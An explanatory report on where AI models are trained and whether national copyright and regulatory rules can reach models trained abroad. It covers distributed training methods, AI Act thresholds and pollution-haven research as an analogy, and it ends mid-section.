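# Where AI models are trained and whether national rules can reach models trained abroad

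## How models are trained and why the place matters in law

An artificial intelligence model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer arrives at by running data through the program, a process called training. Training happens on machines in a particular country, and that country's law applies to it, but the developer can sell the finished model in dozens of other countries. So if a state restricts training, say by requiring permission before anyone copies novels or news articles for it, its residents may still use models trained abroad under looser rules. Governments, lawyers and economists disagree about how serious this is and what a state can do about it. Most of the argument so far has been about copyright, where national rules on training differ widely and where authors, publishers and picture agencies have gone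 to court.

### From raw data to a released model

Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, start by collecting training material, often billions of items. Some of it is licensed. Reddit, the discussion site, for example, has agreed to let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts. Much of the rest comes from the open web without a licence, often through intermediaries described in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Common Crawl copies web pages in bulk and hosts the copies for others to use. The LAION image collections hold only links and captions, so each developer who uses them has to download the pictures. The Pile, a collection of text datasets, once included Books3, a set of pirated books.

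The developer then prepares the data by removing duplicates, filtering out explicit or low-quality material, and breaking text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the computer handles as numbers. Developers often compress images too, keeping features such as shapes and textures and discarding the individual pixels. These steps create further copies, some of which last only moments.

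In the main training run, or pre-training, a text model repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of text by assigning a probability to every token that might follow. The software scores each prediction by the probability the model gave to the token that really followed. The usual score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.3 (lower is better). For each weight, the software works out whether a slight increase or decrease would have improved the score, and shifts the weight accordingly. These small shifts, repeated across the whole collection of text, produce the model. This is the stage that needs large data centres full of specialised chips. A single text usually moves the weights very little, but material that recurs often enough can be stored in them in a form that users can extract, which researchers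 call memorisation.

Fine-tuning follows, on smaller and more specialised data. To turn a text predictor into an assistant, people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. A second model learns from the rankings and helps to train the first. Other developers can also fine-tune a model long after its release. The UK government notes that many British developers take a base model from the United States or China and adapt it to a task such as legal research. One method, low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers.

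A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on servers it controls and selling access over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, as developers of "open-weight" models do. The data centre used for training stays in one place, but border controls and distance do little to slow the model's release elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about four and a half hours.

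### Territoriality

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs acts done on its own territory, regardless of the author's nationality or where the author first published the work. Copyright gives an owner control over certain acts, the oldest of which is copying. Developers copy works when they download a dataset, when they prepare it, and usually during the training run. Each copy is stored on a drive or a chip, and the law of the country where that hardware is located determines whether making the copy was lawful.

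Suppose a developer downloads a British novel to servers in Virginia and trains on it there. US law decides whether that copy infringed. British law might well have required a licence for the same act in Manchester, but it does not apply to the copy in Virginia. The sale of the finished model in Britain is a separate act, and one that need not involve copying the novel at all. (It might, if the weights contain a copy of the book; the English courts took up a version of that problem in Getty Images v Stability AI.)

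International treaties narrow the differences between countries without removing them. They set minimum standards for who gets rights, in which kinds of work and for how long, so the novel has protection almost everywhere. They leave exceptions largely to each state, within a limit known as the three-step test: an exception must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. States have interpreted that limit very differently for training. In *Location Is All You Need*, the copyright lawyer Rättzén (2024) calls the result a loophole, because a developer can copy on a large scale where that is lawful, then sell the model where the same copying would have been an infringement.

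### What five jurisdictions allow

The United States has no copyright exception written for training, so developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts weigh case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use (including whether it is "transformative"), the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for it. The first appellate ruling on AI training came in September 2026 and went against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search engine using some 25,000 training memos. A contractor's writers had based the questions in these memos on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. ROSS then advertised its product as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices. Writing for the Third Circuit, a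 federal appeals court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use. The opinion called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The ruling is an uncertain guide to chatbots, because ROSS's product returned passages from existing judicial opinions and generated no text of its own.

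Only trial courts have ruled on large language models so far, and the developers have done better than the copyright holders. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the two main rulings. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge held that training was fair use but that building a general library out of pirated books was not; the parties settled. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge thought training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not developed their case. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) calls these opposite rulings, which is a bit loose, since both companies won on the training itself. The main pending case is the combined litigation in Manhattan that includes The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked in September 2026 for a decision on fair use without a trial, and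 in November the judge accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The federal government has sided with the developers in that case, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

The European Union has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means copying works in order to analyse them automatically. One is for scientific research, and the other is open to anyone, including companies. Rightsholders can opt out of the second, but for works online they must do so in machine-readable form. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has now been asked whether the general exception covers training generative models, in a suit by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar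 (2026), the court's adviser in the case, argues that training involves acts of reproduction, and his treatment of the three-step test suggests that the exception covers them. His opinion does not bind the court, which may not decide the question at all. According to the CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges to reject the training questions as inadmissible, because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publisher's right covers.

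The United Kingdom is the strictest of the five. Copying a protected work there to train a commercial model infringes copyright unless the developer has a licence or the copying falls under a narrow exception, such as those for temporary copies and non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broad exception that rights holders could opt out of, close to the EU's. Most respondents to the consultation rejected it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred this option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

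Japan permits the use of works for data analysis, including AI development, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" the work expresses and the use does not unreasonably prejudice the owner. According to the UK government's summary of guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the exception does not cover generating material similar to protected works, using datasets sold expressly for analysis, or using material behind technical barriers. Those barriers include the robots.txt files that website owners use to tell web crawlers to stay away.

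Singapore goes further with an exception for computational data analysis that expressly permits training machine-learning systems and applies to both commercial and non-commercial users. Users must have lawful access to the material, but they may work from infringing copies if they don't know the copies infringe.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, sorts such regimes into three groups, from loosest to strictest: near-unrestricted access in Asia, the EU's opt-out, and licence-first systems. This grouping is roughly right, though "near-unrestricted" is a poor description of Japan, which has a list of carve-outs. The United States also has no obvious place in it, because the answer there depends on cases that are still open. In December 2025, a working paper from India's government proposed a compulsory blanket licence, under which developers could train on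 any work they can lawfully access but would have to pay for it. Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception.

### Other rules on training

Copyright is the most litigated area of law at this stage, but other laws apply too. Web text contains a lot of personal data, and privacy law governs its collection and use whether or not anyone holds copyright in it. Many privacy statutes also apply to conduct abroad, and Rättzén lists examples from the EU, California, Australia, Brazil and China, among others. California's Training Data Transparency Act requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, including those that arise during development, and to protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. A developer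 choosing where to train is therefore choosing among sets of rules that cover privacy, disclosure, safety and security as well as copyright.

### Two arguments about strict rules

Training-location arbitrage means training a model in one country to avoid a stricter rule in another, while still selling there. The possibility has been part of the policy debate for years. OpenAI told the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers to training could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints" (quoted in Rättzén). Biga gives European legislators a similar warning, arguing that technology capital is highly mobile.

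1. Rules on training differ between countries, and strict rules cost developers more than lax ones, in licence fees, in lost data or in legal risk.
2. Training is easy to move. Data and weights travel over networks, and a developer can rent or build computing power in many countries.
3. The saving from moving outweighs the other reasons for choosing a place, such as available computing power, energy prices, public support for young companies and the rest of the regulatory environment.
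4. Strict rules therefore only send training abroad. The strict country loses the activity, and its residents go on using models that developers trained in the way the rules forbid.

The reply is that even if training can move, the developer still wants customers in the strict country. That country then becomes an importing state, one whose residents use a model trained elsewhere. It can attach its conditions to the sale and leave the training itself to foreign law. Such a market-access rule applies because someone sells or uses the product in the state, wherever the developer made it. Some respondents to the British consultation wanted roughly this when they argued that UK copyright law should apply to models trained overseas. The market-access argument also has four premises.

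1. A state may make sale on its territory depend on how a developer trained the model, even when all of the training took place abroad.
2. International trade law permits a condition of that kind.
3. The state can check whether a developer has met the condition, although the data, the machines and the records are in another country.
4. Developers will comply in order to keep the market, and will not withdraw from it or offer it a different product.

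If all four hold, the strict country's rule governs how models sold there are made, wherever the data centre is, and a developer saves nothing on those models by moving the training.

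## What counts as the place of training

A developer may train a model in several countries. The company may have its headquarters in one country and its engineers in others. It may collect web pages on one set of servers, store the dataset on another, and do the main training run on chips on a different continent. Someone else may fine-tune the model a year later.

For copyright, the location of the servers matters most, and Rättzén finds that courts have usually had little trouble placing an act of copying. The company's seat affects where people can conveniently sue it, but not which country's law governs the copy. The location of staff is harder to deal with. An engineer in London can type a command that starts a download in Virginia, and courts disagree about whether the command counts as an act in London.

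### One model, five countries

A developer might run its crawler on servers in Germany, store the dataset in Ireland, do the main training run in Texas, fine-tune the model in a Gulf state and sell access to it in London.

| Step | What local copyright law governs | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping, Germany | Copies the crawler makes on German servers, under the EU exception with its opt-out | Copies made after the files leave |
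| Storage, Ireland | The stored dataset, under the same EU exception | The run in Texas |
| Main run, Texas | Copies loaded onto the cluster and made during the run, under fair use | The earlier copying in Europe |
| Fine-tuning, Gulf state | Copies of the fine-tuning material | The original dataset, which never went there |
| Sale, London | Outputs that reproduce protected works for British users, and possibly the weights, if a customer downloads them and they contain copies | All the copying in the other four places |

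British law, the strictest of these on training, does not apply to any of the copying. A British novelist has some protection against the outputs, because the right to communicate a work to the public can apply to a service run from abroad. European courts require the service to target customers in the country; being accessible there is not enough. A company whose chatbot reproduces chapters for paying customers in London therefore risks liability wherever its servers are. It is probably safe if the chatbot was trained on the same chapters but never reproduces them.

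Other laws apply to other steps. *Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's data protection regulation restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. Sending the dataset from Ireland to Texas therefore raises a legal question separate from copyright. The AI Act's duties on model providers start when someone supplies the model in the EU, so offering it to customers in Dublin would trigger them, but scraping in Germany does not.

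To avoid the EU's opt-out rule, this developer only has to run the crawler and keep the dataset in Texas, without moving any chips. It has to be thorough, though, because even one infringing act in a strict country can be expensive. In a case about Jimi Hendrix recordings, an English court found that infringing distribution in the UK had directly caused losses worldwide.

### Rättzén's loophole

Rättzén's argument that international copyright law permits this kind of arrangement runs as follows.

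1. The law of the server's location governs the copying, and some countries permit copying for training while others do not.
2. A developer can put its servers in a permissive country. If its staff stay in a strict one, their instructions at most contribute to the copying, and most courts judge a contribution by the law that governs the main act. If the copying is lawful where it happens, helping with it is lawful too.
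3. If the staff and the business move as well, nothing connects the copying to the strict country.
4. The developer then sells the finished model in the strict country. The sale does not repeat the copying, and most outputs do not resemble any one work closely enough to infringe.

The argument needs several conditions. Every copy has to arise in a permissive country, including the temporary ones. The weights must not themselves count as a copy in the country of sale, or must stay on servers elsewhere. The strict country also must not have a market-access rule on training, which the EU now has for general-purpose models. (Rättzén would close the gap by borrowing from patent law, which in many countries covers imported products of a patented process.)

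The second step, on staff who give instructions from a strict country, is the easiest to challenge. In *Subafilms* (1994), a US federal appeals court held that merely authorising copies abroad does not infringe US copyright. But six years earlier, another appeals court had held in *Update Art* that US law may reach copying abroad if an infringement inside the US made it possible. German and Swedish courts have treated an offer made at home to sell goods abroad as a domestic patent infringement, although Sweden's Supreme Court decided in 2005 that ordering infringing designs from a foreign manufacturer was not an infringement in Sweden. In *Illumina v Premaitha* (2017), the English High Court found that a blood-testing service infringed a British patent even though the computer processing took place abroad, partly because the patent would otherwise be easy to evade by sending data to a foreign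 computer.

Rättzén answers that an offer or a broadcast can be made in one country and received in another, while a copy is made entirely on the server that holds it. That seems the right reading of the law, though a developer with all its engineers in London still risks a British judge disagreeing. Stability AI, a British company, relied on the location of both its staff and its servers when Getty Images sued it, and Getty failed to show that any training had taken place in the UK.

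Rättzén writes that datasets and the people who train models "can be relocated almost anywhere with little difficulty", but notes that as of 2024 no developer had visibly done so. The claim is true of datasets but much less true of a few hundred engineers with families, and the main training run needs a specialised data centre.

### Training spread over several countries

The chips in a training run have to keep their weights in agreement, which they normally do several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, the standard methods need links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few millionths of a second. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips connected in this way. Developers have to build or rent such a cluster, which limits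 the countries where they can train.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for standard training methods. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Each exchange of updates would take about eight days over a typical home connection, and the run needed some 235,000 exchanges, so training would take around 5,000 years.

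Researchers have made this practical mainly by having the sites communicate less often and send less each time. In the DiLoCo method, all the sites start from the same weights, and each trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps. Each site then sends only the difference, which is the starting weights minus its new weights. The sites average these differences, subtract the average from the starting weights, and start again from the result. In tests, DiLoCo ran for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the amount of computing by 1.5.

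In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined this with heavy compression to train a model of 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed value. This made each message about 146 times smaller, and because participants sent one only every 30 steps, each sent roughly 4,400 times less data than with a full exchange at every step. Participants stored the changes they left out and added them to their next update, so small changes were not lost. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight high-end chips, and they spent 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of computing. Training INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model a seventh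 of the size, had required 8.3 minutes of exchange for every 38 minutes of computing.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size. That is respectable for a run over ordinary internet links, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. By a common approximation of six operations per weight per token, the whole run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a twentieth of the 10²⁵ at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the biggest models. It expected them not to catch up this decade, although the computing they used was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the biggest models. The methods are still improving. *SPICE* (2026), for example, reports better training under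 tight limits on communication when each site exchanges fewer values with more partners.

Spreading a training run across several countries is a poor way to avoid copyright law, though, because it exposes the run to the law of each country where the data is copied. Covenant's participants each downloaded portions of the dataset before training on them, so copies were made wherever the participants were. One participant in Manchester would have brought the run back under British copyright law.

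Avraham and colleagues instead split a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven groups of layers. Each machine held one group, so nobody had the whole model. The 330 contributing machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained it over 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. The programs that read the training text and route it through the layers don't need graphics chips, so most of the computing can take place in countries where nobody stores the text. A regulator looking for the place of training would then find the text in some countries and parts of the model in others.

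Iacob and colleagues use distributed training to comply with local rules. In their design, each organisation keeps its data at home under its own country's law and shares only changes to the model. They add privacy protections because those changes can leak information about the data. They tested the design on tiny models, with at most 250 million weights.

A large company linking its own data centres is more likely than a volunteer project to train a leading model in several countries. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes the two, which matters here because the company can choose every site and therefore which countries' laws apply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an illustrative training run that draws ten gigawatts from a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge single sites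 first, and they would spread out to get more electricity.

### Foreign models modified at home

A firm can also fine-tune a foreign base model, as many British developers do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) stress in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that fine-tuning requires no knowledge of how the original developer built the model. A British firm that fine-tunes a model in Leeds must follow British law when it copies its fine-tuning material. British law does not reach the much larger body of text used to train the original model, unless the model's weights count as a copy of some of that text.

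Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a model may become a "provider", with duties to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its powers to enforce these duties took effect in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August.

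The one-third threshold is high. Lidin and colleagues turned their model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% of what they had used for the main run. An outside firm would need some 370 billion tokens to reach the threshold. With 14.8 billion, it could train on roughly 100,000 novels without having to produce a copyright policy or a data summary under the Act, though copyright law would still apply to the copying. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as intended, with modifiers becoming providers only "in exceptional circumstances". Even then, their duties cover only the modification and the data they added.

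The original developer remains responsible for the original training, even if it supplied the model outside the EU and another firm built it into a product for sale in the EU. If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the firm selling the product becomes the provider instead, though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

### Models trained on other models

The connection to the original data is weaker still when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a London company asks a model trained in Texas ten million questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company does all its copying in Britain, but it copies the answers, not the novels the Texas model was trained on. Unless some of the answers reproduce protected passages, a novelist has little basis for a copyright claim against the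 company.

The Commission's rules for counting computing also treat the two routes differently when testing for systemic risk. A developer that starts from someone else's weights must add the computing that produced those weights to its own total, but one that distils need not count the computing used to train the parent model. If the generated answers are not public, it must count the computing used to generate them, including those it discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts all 100. So a company could distil a parent that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, use 4 × 10²⁴ to generate answers and train its own model, and stay below the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can still designate the new model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, regardless of where the parent was trained.

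## What research on pollution havens shows about relocation

Economists have debated a similar relocation argument about pollution since the 1970s. In this argument, rich countries tighten their pollution rules, factories move to poorer countries with laxer ones, and people in the rich countries keep buying the same goods. The United States surveyed its factories' compliance costs for two decades, and nobody has comparable data for AI training. The pollution studies are therefore a useful guide to how much a costly rule changes where firms produce, as long as the two kinds of production are alike in the ways that affect that choice.

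### The effect and the hypothesis

Copeland and Taylor (2003) complained in *Trade, Growth and the Environment* that the debate lacked a common language. Economists now distinguish two claims that are often confused. The pollution haven effect is the finding that stricter environmental rules reduce, at the margin, polluting production in a country. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that, under free trade, lax rules determine where polluting industry goes, so that it gathers in the countries with the weakest rules.

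The pollution haven effect is necessary for the pollution haven hypothesis to be true, but not sufficient. A country with tough rules, cheap capital and skilled workers may lose a few plants to its rules and still export a great deal of steel. Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* therefore treats the hypothesis as a chain of links, each of which needs its own evidence. The relocation argument about AI is a similar chain. If its premises hold for a few developers, a country with strict rules loses some training, which is the equivalent of the pollution haven effect. The conclusion that strict rules *only* send training abroad requires something close to the hypothesis.

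A firm's decision comes down to an inequality. It moves if

S > M + A

where S is what it saves on compliance, M is the one-off cost of moving, and A is the value of the advantages it gives up, such as good suppliers or nearby customers. The firm has to add up S and A over the years for which it expects the rules to differ.

Suppose a factory costs $500 million a year to run and spends 2% of that on compliance. Moving to a country with no rules would save $10 million a year, or $100 million over ten years, ignoring interest. If longer shipping routes add 1% to its running costs, that takes back $50 million, so the move pays only if the firm can set up abroad for less than $50 million. That would be difficult for a plant of this size. The cost of moving is much smaller for a firm that was going to build a new plant anyway, because it only counts the difference between building at home and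 building abroad. New investment can therefore move abroad while old factories stay. If costs other than compliance are lower abroad, for example because energy is cheaper, the firm may leave whatever the rules are.

### Why the early studies found so little

Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, the United States spent more than $1 trillion on pollution control and went from balanced trade to a chronic deficit. Many people suspected a connection. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, found over a hundred potentially relevant studies. The estimated effects of environmental regulation on exports, trade flows and plant locations were small, statistically insignificant, or dependent on the choice of statistical model.

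They offered several reasons. Compliance averaged only about 2% of American industry's total production costs, so differences in wages, energy and raw materials could easily outweigh it. America's main rich competitors had rules nearly as strict. Multinationals were reluctant to build substandard plants abroad, especially after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, and local firms in developing countries often installed more pollution control than the law required. The data were also poor. Only two of the studies allowed for differences in the "regulatory climate", meaning the delays and lawsuits that come with regulation, which may deter firms more than having to install pollution-control equipment. This omission matters for AI because much of the burden so far has been litigation.

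In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Levinson and Taylor thought that pollution control's small share of costs did not explain earlier findings. A small cost should have a small effect, but some studies had found that heavily regulated industries were leading exporters. Levinson and Taylor attributed these results to how economists had measured the effect of regulation on trade.

Countries differ in ways the data do not record. Canada has natural resources that suit it to dirty industries such as pulp and metals, and Mexico has cheap labour that suits it to cleaner assembly work. Trade at a single point in time mostly reflects those advantages. The data also left out foreign rules, so if Mexico tightened its rules at the same time as the United States, the American change would seem to have had no effect.

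The other problem is a form of reverse causation. Suppose a sector has two industries of equal size, one spending 1% of its value added on compliance and the other 9%, for an average of 5%. If the government tightens the rules and the dirtier industry moves abroad, the sector's average falls to a little over 1% just as its imports rise. An economist with only the sector averages would conclude that *lower* compliance costs go with higher imports.

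Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Mexico and Canada from 1977 to 1986 in about 130 manufacturing sectors. They compared each sector with itself over time to control for fixed differences between sectors. A 1% rise in a sector's compliance costs was associated with a 0.2% rise in net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico and a 0.4% rise from Canada.

To address reverse causation, Levinson and Taylor needed something that changed a sector's compliance costs without depending on its trade. American states set much of environmental policy, and different sectors cluster in different states. A state may change its rules for every sector if its residents get richer or its other industries pollute more. Levinson and Taylor predicted each sector's costs from such changes in the states where it had been located in 1977, and used the predictions instead of the reported costs. The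 estimates rose to 0.4% for Mexico and 0.6% for Canada.

These predictors failed the Sargan test, a standard check, which suggests that at least one of them affected imports in some other way. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction looks much clearer, because eight versions of the calculation all gave a larger effect than the simple comparison over time, for both countries.

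For the average sector, higher compliance costs explained roughly a tenth of the growth in US trade with Canada and Mexico. This effect appeared even though the levels of trade with these neighbours in that period were the opposite of what the pollution haven hypothesis predicts. The United States tended to buy its cleaner goods from Mexico and its dirtier ones from Canada, which presumably had the stricter rules. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies of American trade, including Levinson and Taylor's, that all found that stricter American policy raised net imports.

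### Which industries are mobile

An average across all manufacturing combines industries that can move easily, such as jewellery, with others that move less easily, such as cement. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) asked whether the effect was weak on average but strong in the industries that can move easily. Across the 382 American industries they studied between 1978 and 1992, a 10% rise in compliance costs was associated with a rise of only about 0.4% in net imports, too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

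The study then scored each industry on three obstacles to moving. Shipping costs keep cement works near their customers. Paper mills are hard to move because the firm has to pay for an expensive new plant. Industries such as carpet-making stay clustered because each firm benefits from the workers and know-how nearby.

| Type of industry | Rise in net imports after a 10% rise in compliance costs |
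|---|---|
| Hard to move on all three measures | 0.4% |
| Typical on all three | about 2% |
| Easy to move on all three | 3.2% |

The paper's text describes a "decrease" in net imports at this point, but its coefficients show an increase. When Ederington and colleagues included all three obstacles in one calculation, only the cost of the plant still had a statistically significant influence, and it accounted for most of the difference between industries.

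The researchers also tested the popular explanation that compliance costs are too small to matter in most industries. If that were true, the industries with the highest costs should have reacted most, but they reacted less than others. The gap mostly disappeared after accounting for how easily each industry could move. Heavy polluters tend to own expensive plants and sell heavy goods, so they stay where they are and pay the compliance costs. Applied to AI, this means that the size of the compliance bill alone is not enough to predict whether developers will leave or stay.

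The rules also have to differ between the trading partners. Ederington and colleagues found a clear effect on trade with developing countries but none on trade with other rich countries. Levinson and Taylor did find an effect on trade with Canada, so production may sometimes move between rich countries too.

### Lead recycling in Mexico

Trade figures don't show whether a factory abroad expanded because of the rule, or what happened to the people living next to it. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) examines both questions for one industry, the recycling of used car batteries. Recyclers break up the batteries and melt down the lead, which pollutes the air around the plant. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5.

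In the United States, airborne lead levels near plants that had exceeded the new limit fell by 44% relative to levels near plants that already met it. US exports of used batteries to Mexico had been flat for several years, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% from 2008 to 2013, compared with 62% over the previous five years, while similar Mexican industries shrank slightly.

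Tanaka and colleagues measured the harm in Mexico by comparing babies born to mothers living within two miles of a recycling plant with those born to mothers living two to four miles away, before and after the American change. The share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from a base of 9.5%. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mostly serve poorer families, it rose by 4.8 points from a base of 12.8%. They found no significant effect in private hospitals or in other public ones.

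This is one of the clearest cases in the literature of a rule moving production. The paper presents it as a counterexample to the World Bank's 2020 statement that large relocations to countries with laxer standards had not happened. Nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City, and the Mexican production figures come from censuses five years apart that identified between 8 and 15 recycling plants. But the timing, the trade figures and the data on births are consistent with one another.

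American output of recycled lead fell by only 13% between 2007 and 2014. Five of the 15 plants operating in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014, but one company announced a new plant in South Carolina a few months after the limit took effect. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that battery recycling is unusual, because compliance is expensive while both the batteries and the lead are fairly cheap to transport. Even so, the United States kept most of its production and got cleaner air.

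### Carbon leakage

Climate policy provides a more recent test. The EU's emissions trading system requires power stations, factories and airlines to hold a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, while a steelmaker in Turkey needs none. If production moves to countries without this requirement, the emissions move with it, which is known as carbon leakage. The European Commission's *Carbon leakage* explains that industries at risk of this receive a larger share of their permits free.

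Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of such schemes around the world. Some used economic models to forecast the leakage rate, which is the share of a scheme's emission cuts cancelled out by increases elsewhere. Their forecasts ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. (A negative rate means that emissions fell elsewhere too.) The other studies measured what happened after a scheme began, and Chen and colleagues pooled those results by leakage channel.

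| Channel | Studies pooled | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Shifts between branches of one firm | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

A positive number means leakage. Only the interval for investment excludes zero. The studies measure investment in different ways, some by counting subsidiaries, so the estimate of 1.07 is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. This pattern is what the inequality predicts, because firms that already own a plant mostly keep running it, while firms choosing a site for a new one are freer to avoid the rule. Many of the forecasting models miss this because they are built on the assumption that capital cannot move between countries.

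The evidence on how the EU's carbon price affects investment is mixed. Nicolas Koch, a researcher at the Berlin climate institute MCC, told Clean Energy Wire that the "vast majority" of internationally active German companies in the carbon-pricing scheme had not increased their investment outside the EU because of it. The effect was especially small in energy-intensive sectors, where plants are expensive to replace, much as Ederington and colleagues would have expected. Galeotti and D'Arcangelo (2022), in *Environmental Policy and Investment Location*, found that investment did respond to the carbon price, most of all in the dirtiest projects, but that the total diverted was small.

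These reassuring results need qualifying because the EU gave vulnerable industries so many free permits that the scheme cost them much less than the carbon price suggests. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage*, which covers the stricter phase from 2013 to 2020, finds that the scheme pushed polluting firms' investment abroad. An analysis on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, notes that emissions from the regulated industries rose outside the EU as they fell inside it. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it sounds, because industrial growth in Asia would have produced much the same pattern without a carbon price in Europe.

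Leakage does not seem to require a high price. China's regional pilot schemes charged only about $5 a tonne on average, yet studies found that firms shifted both investment and emissions to places outside them. A firm that moves between Chinese provinces stays under the same national government and in the same home market, so M and A are both small and even a modest saving can justify the move.

Electricity is the product most like a trained model, because it travels by wire and buyers don't care where it came from. California and a group of north-eastern states put a price on carbon from power stations while their neighbours did not. Buyers could import power from existing plants across the state line without anyone having to relocate. Modelled estimates of leakage from California's scheme range from 42% to 45%. The measured results are less certain, as the table shows, but coal-fired generation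 outside the regulated areas rose by a small, statistically significant amount.

There is good evidence for a pollution haven effect, which is large in some industries, but little for the pollution haven hypothesis. Countries have lost some production because of strict rules, and they have lost new investment more often than existing plants.

### How far the comparison with AI training holds

Ederington and colleagues suggest that the reasoning behind their results applies to any regulation, and they name labour standards as a case worth testing. Rules on AI training are another such case, though several terms in the inequality seem to be different for AI.

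The cost share of compliance is the hardest term to estimate. In Levinson and Taylor's data, American factories spent about 1.2% of value added on pollution control, ranging from almost nothing for magazine publishers to nearly 12% for smelters of metals such as copper and aluminium. No comparable survey exists for AI developers. A copyright rule that amounts to a modest fee would put them near the factory average. On a training run costing $200 million, a 2% fee is $4 million, and a 5% difference in the price of computing would change the cost by more than twice that amount.

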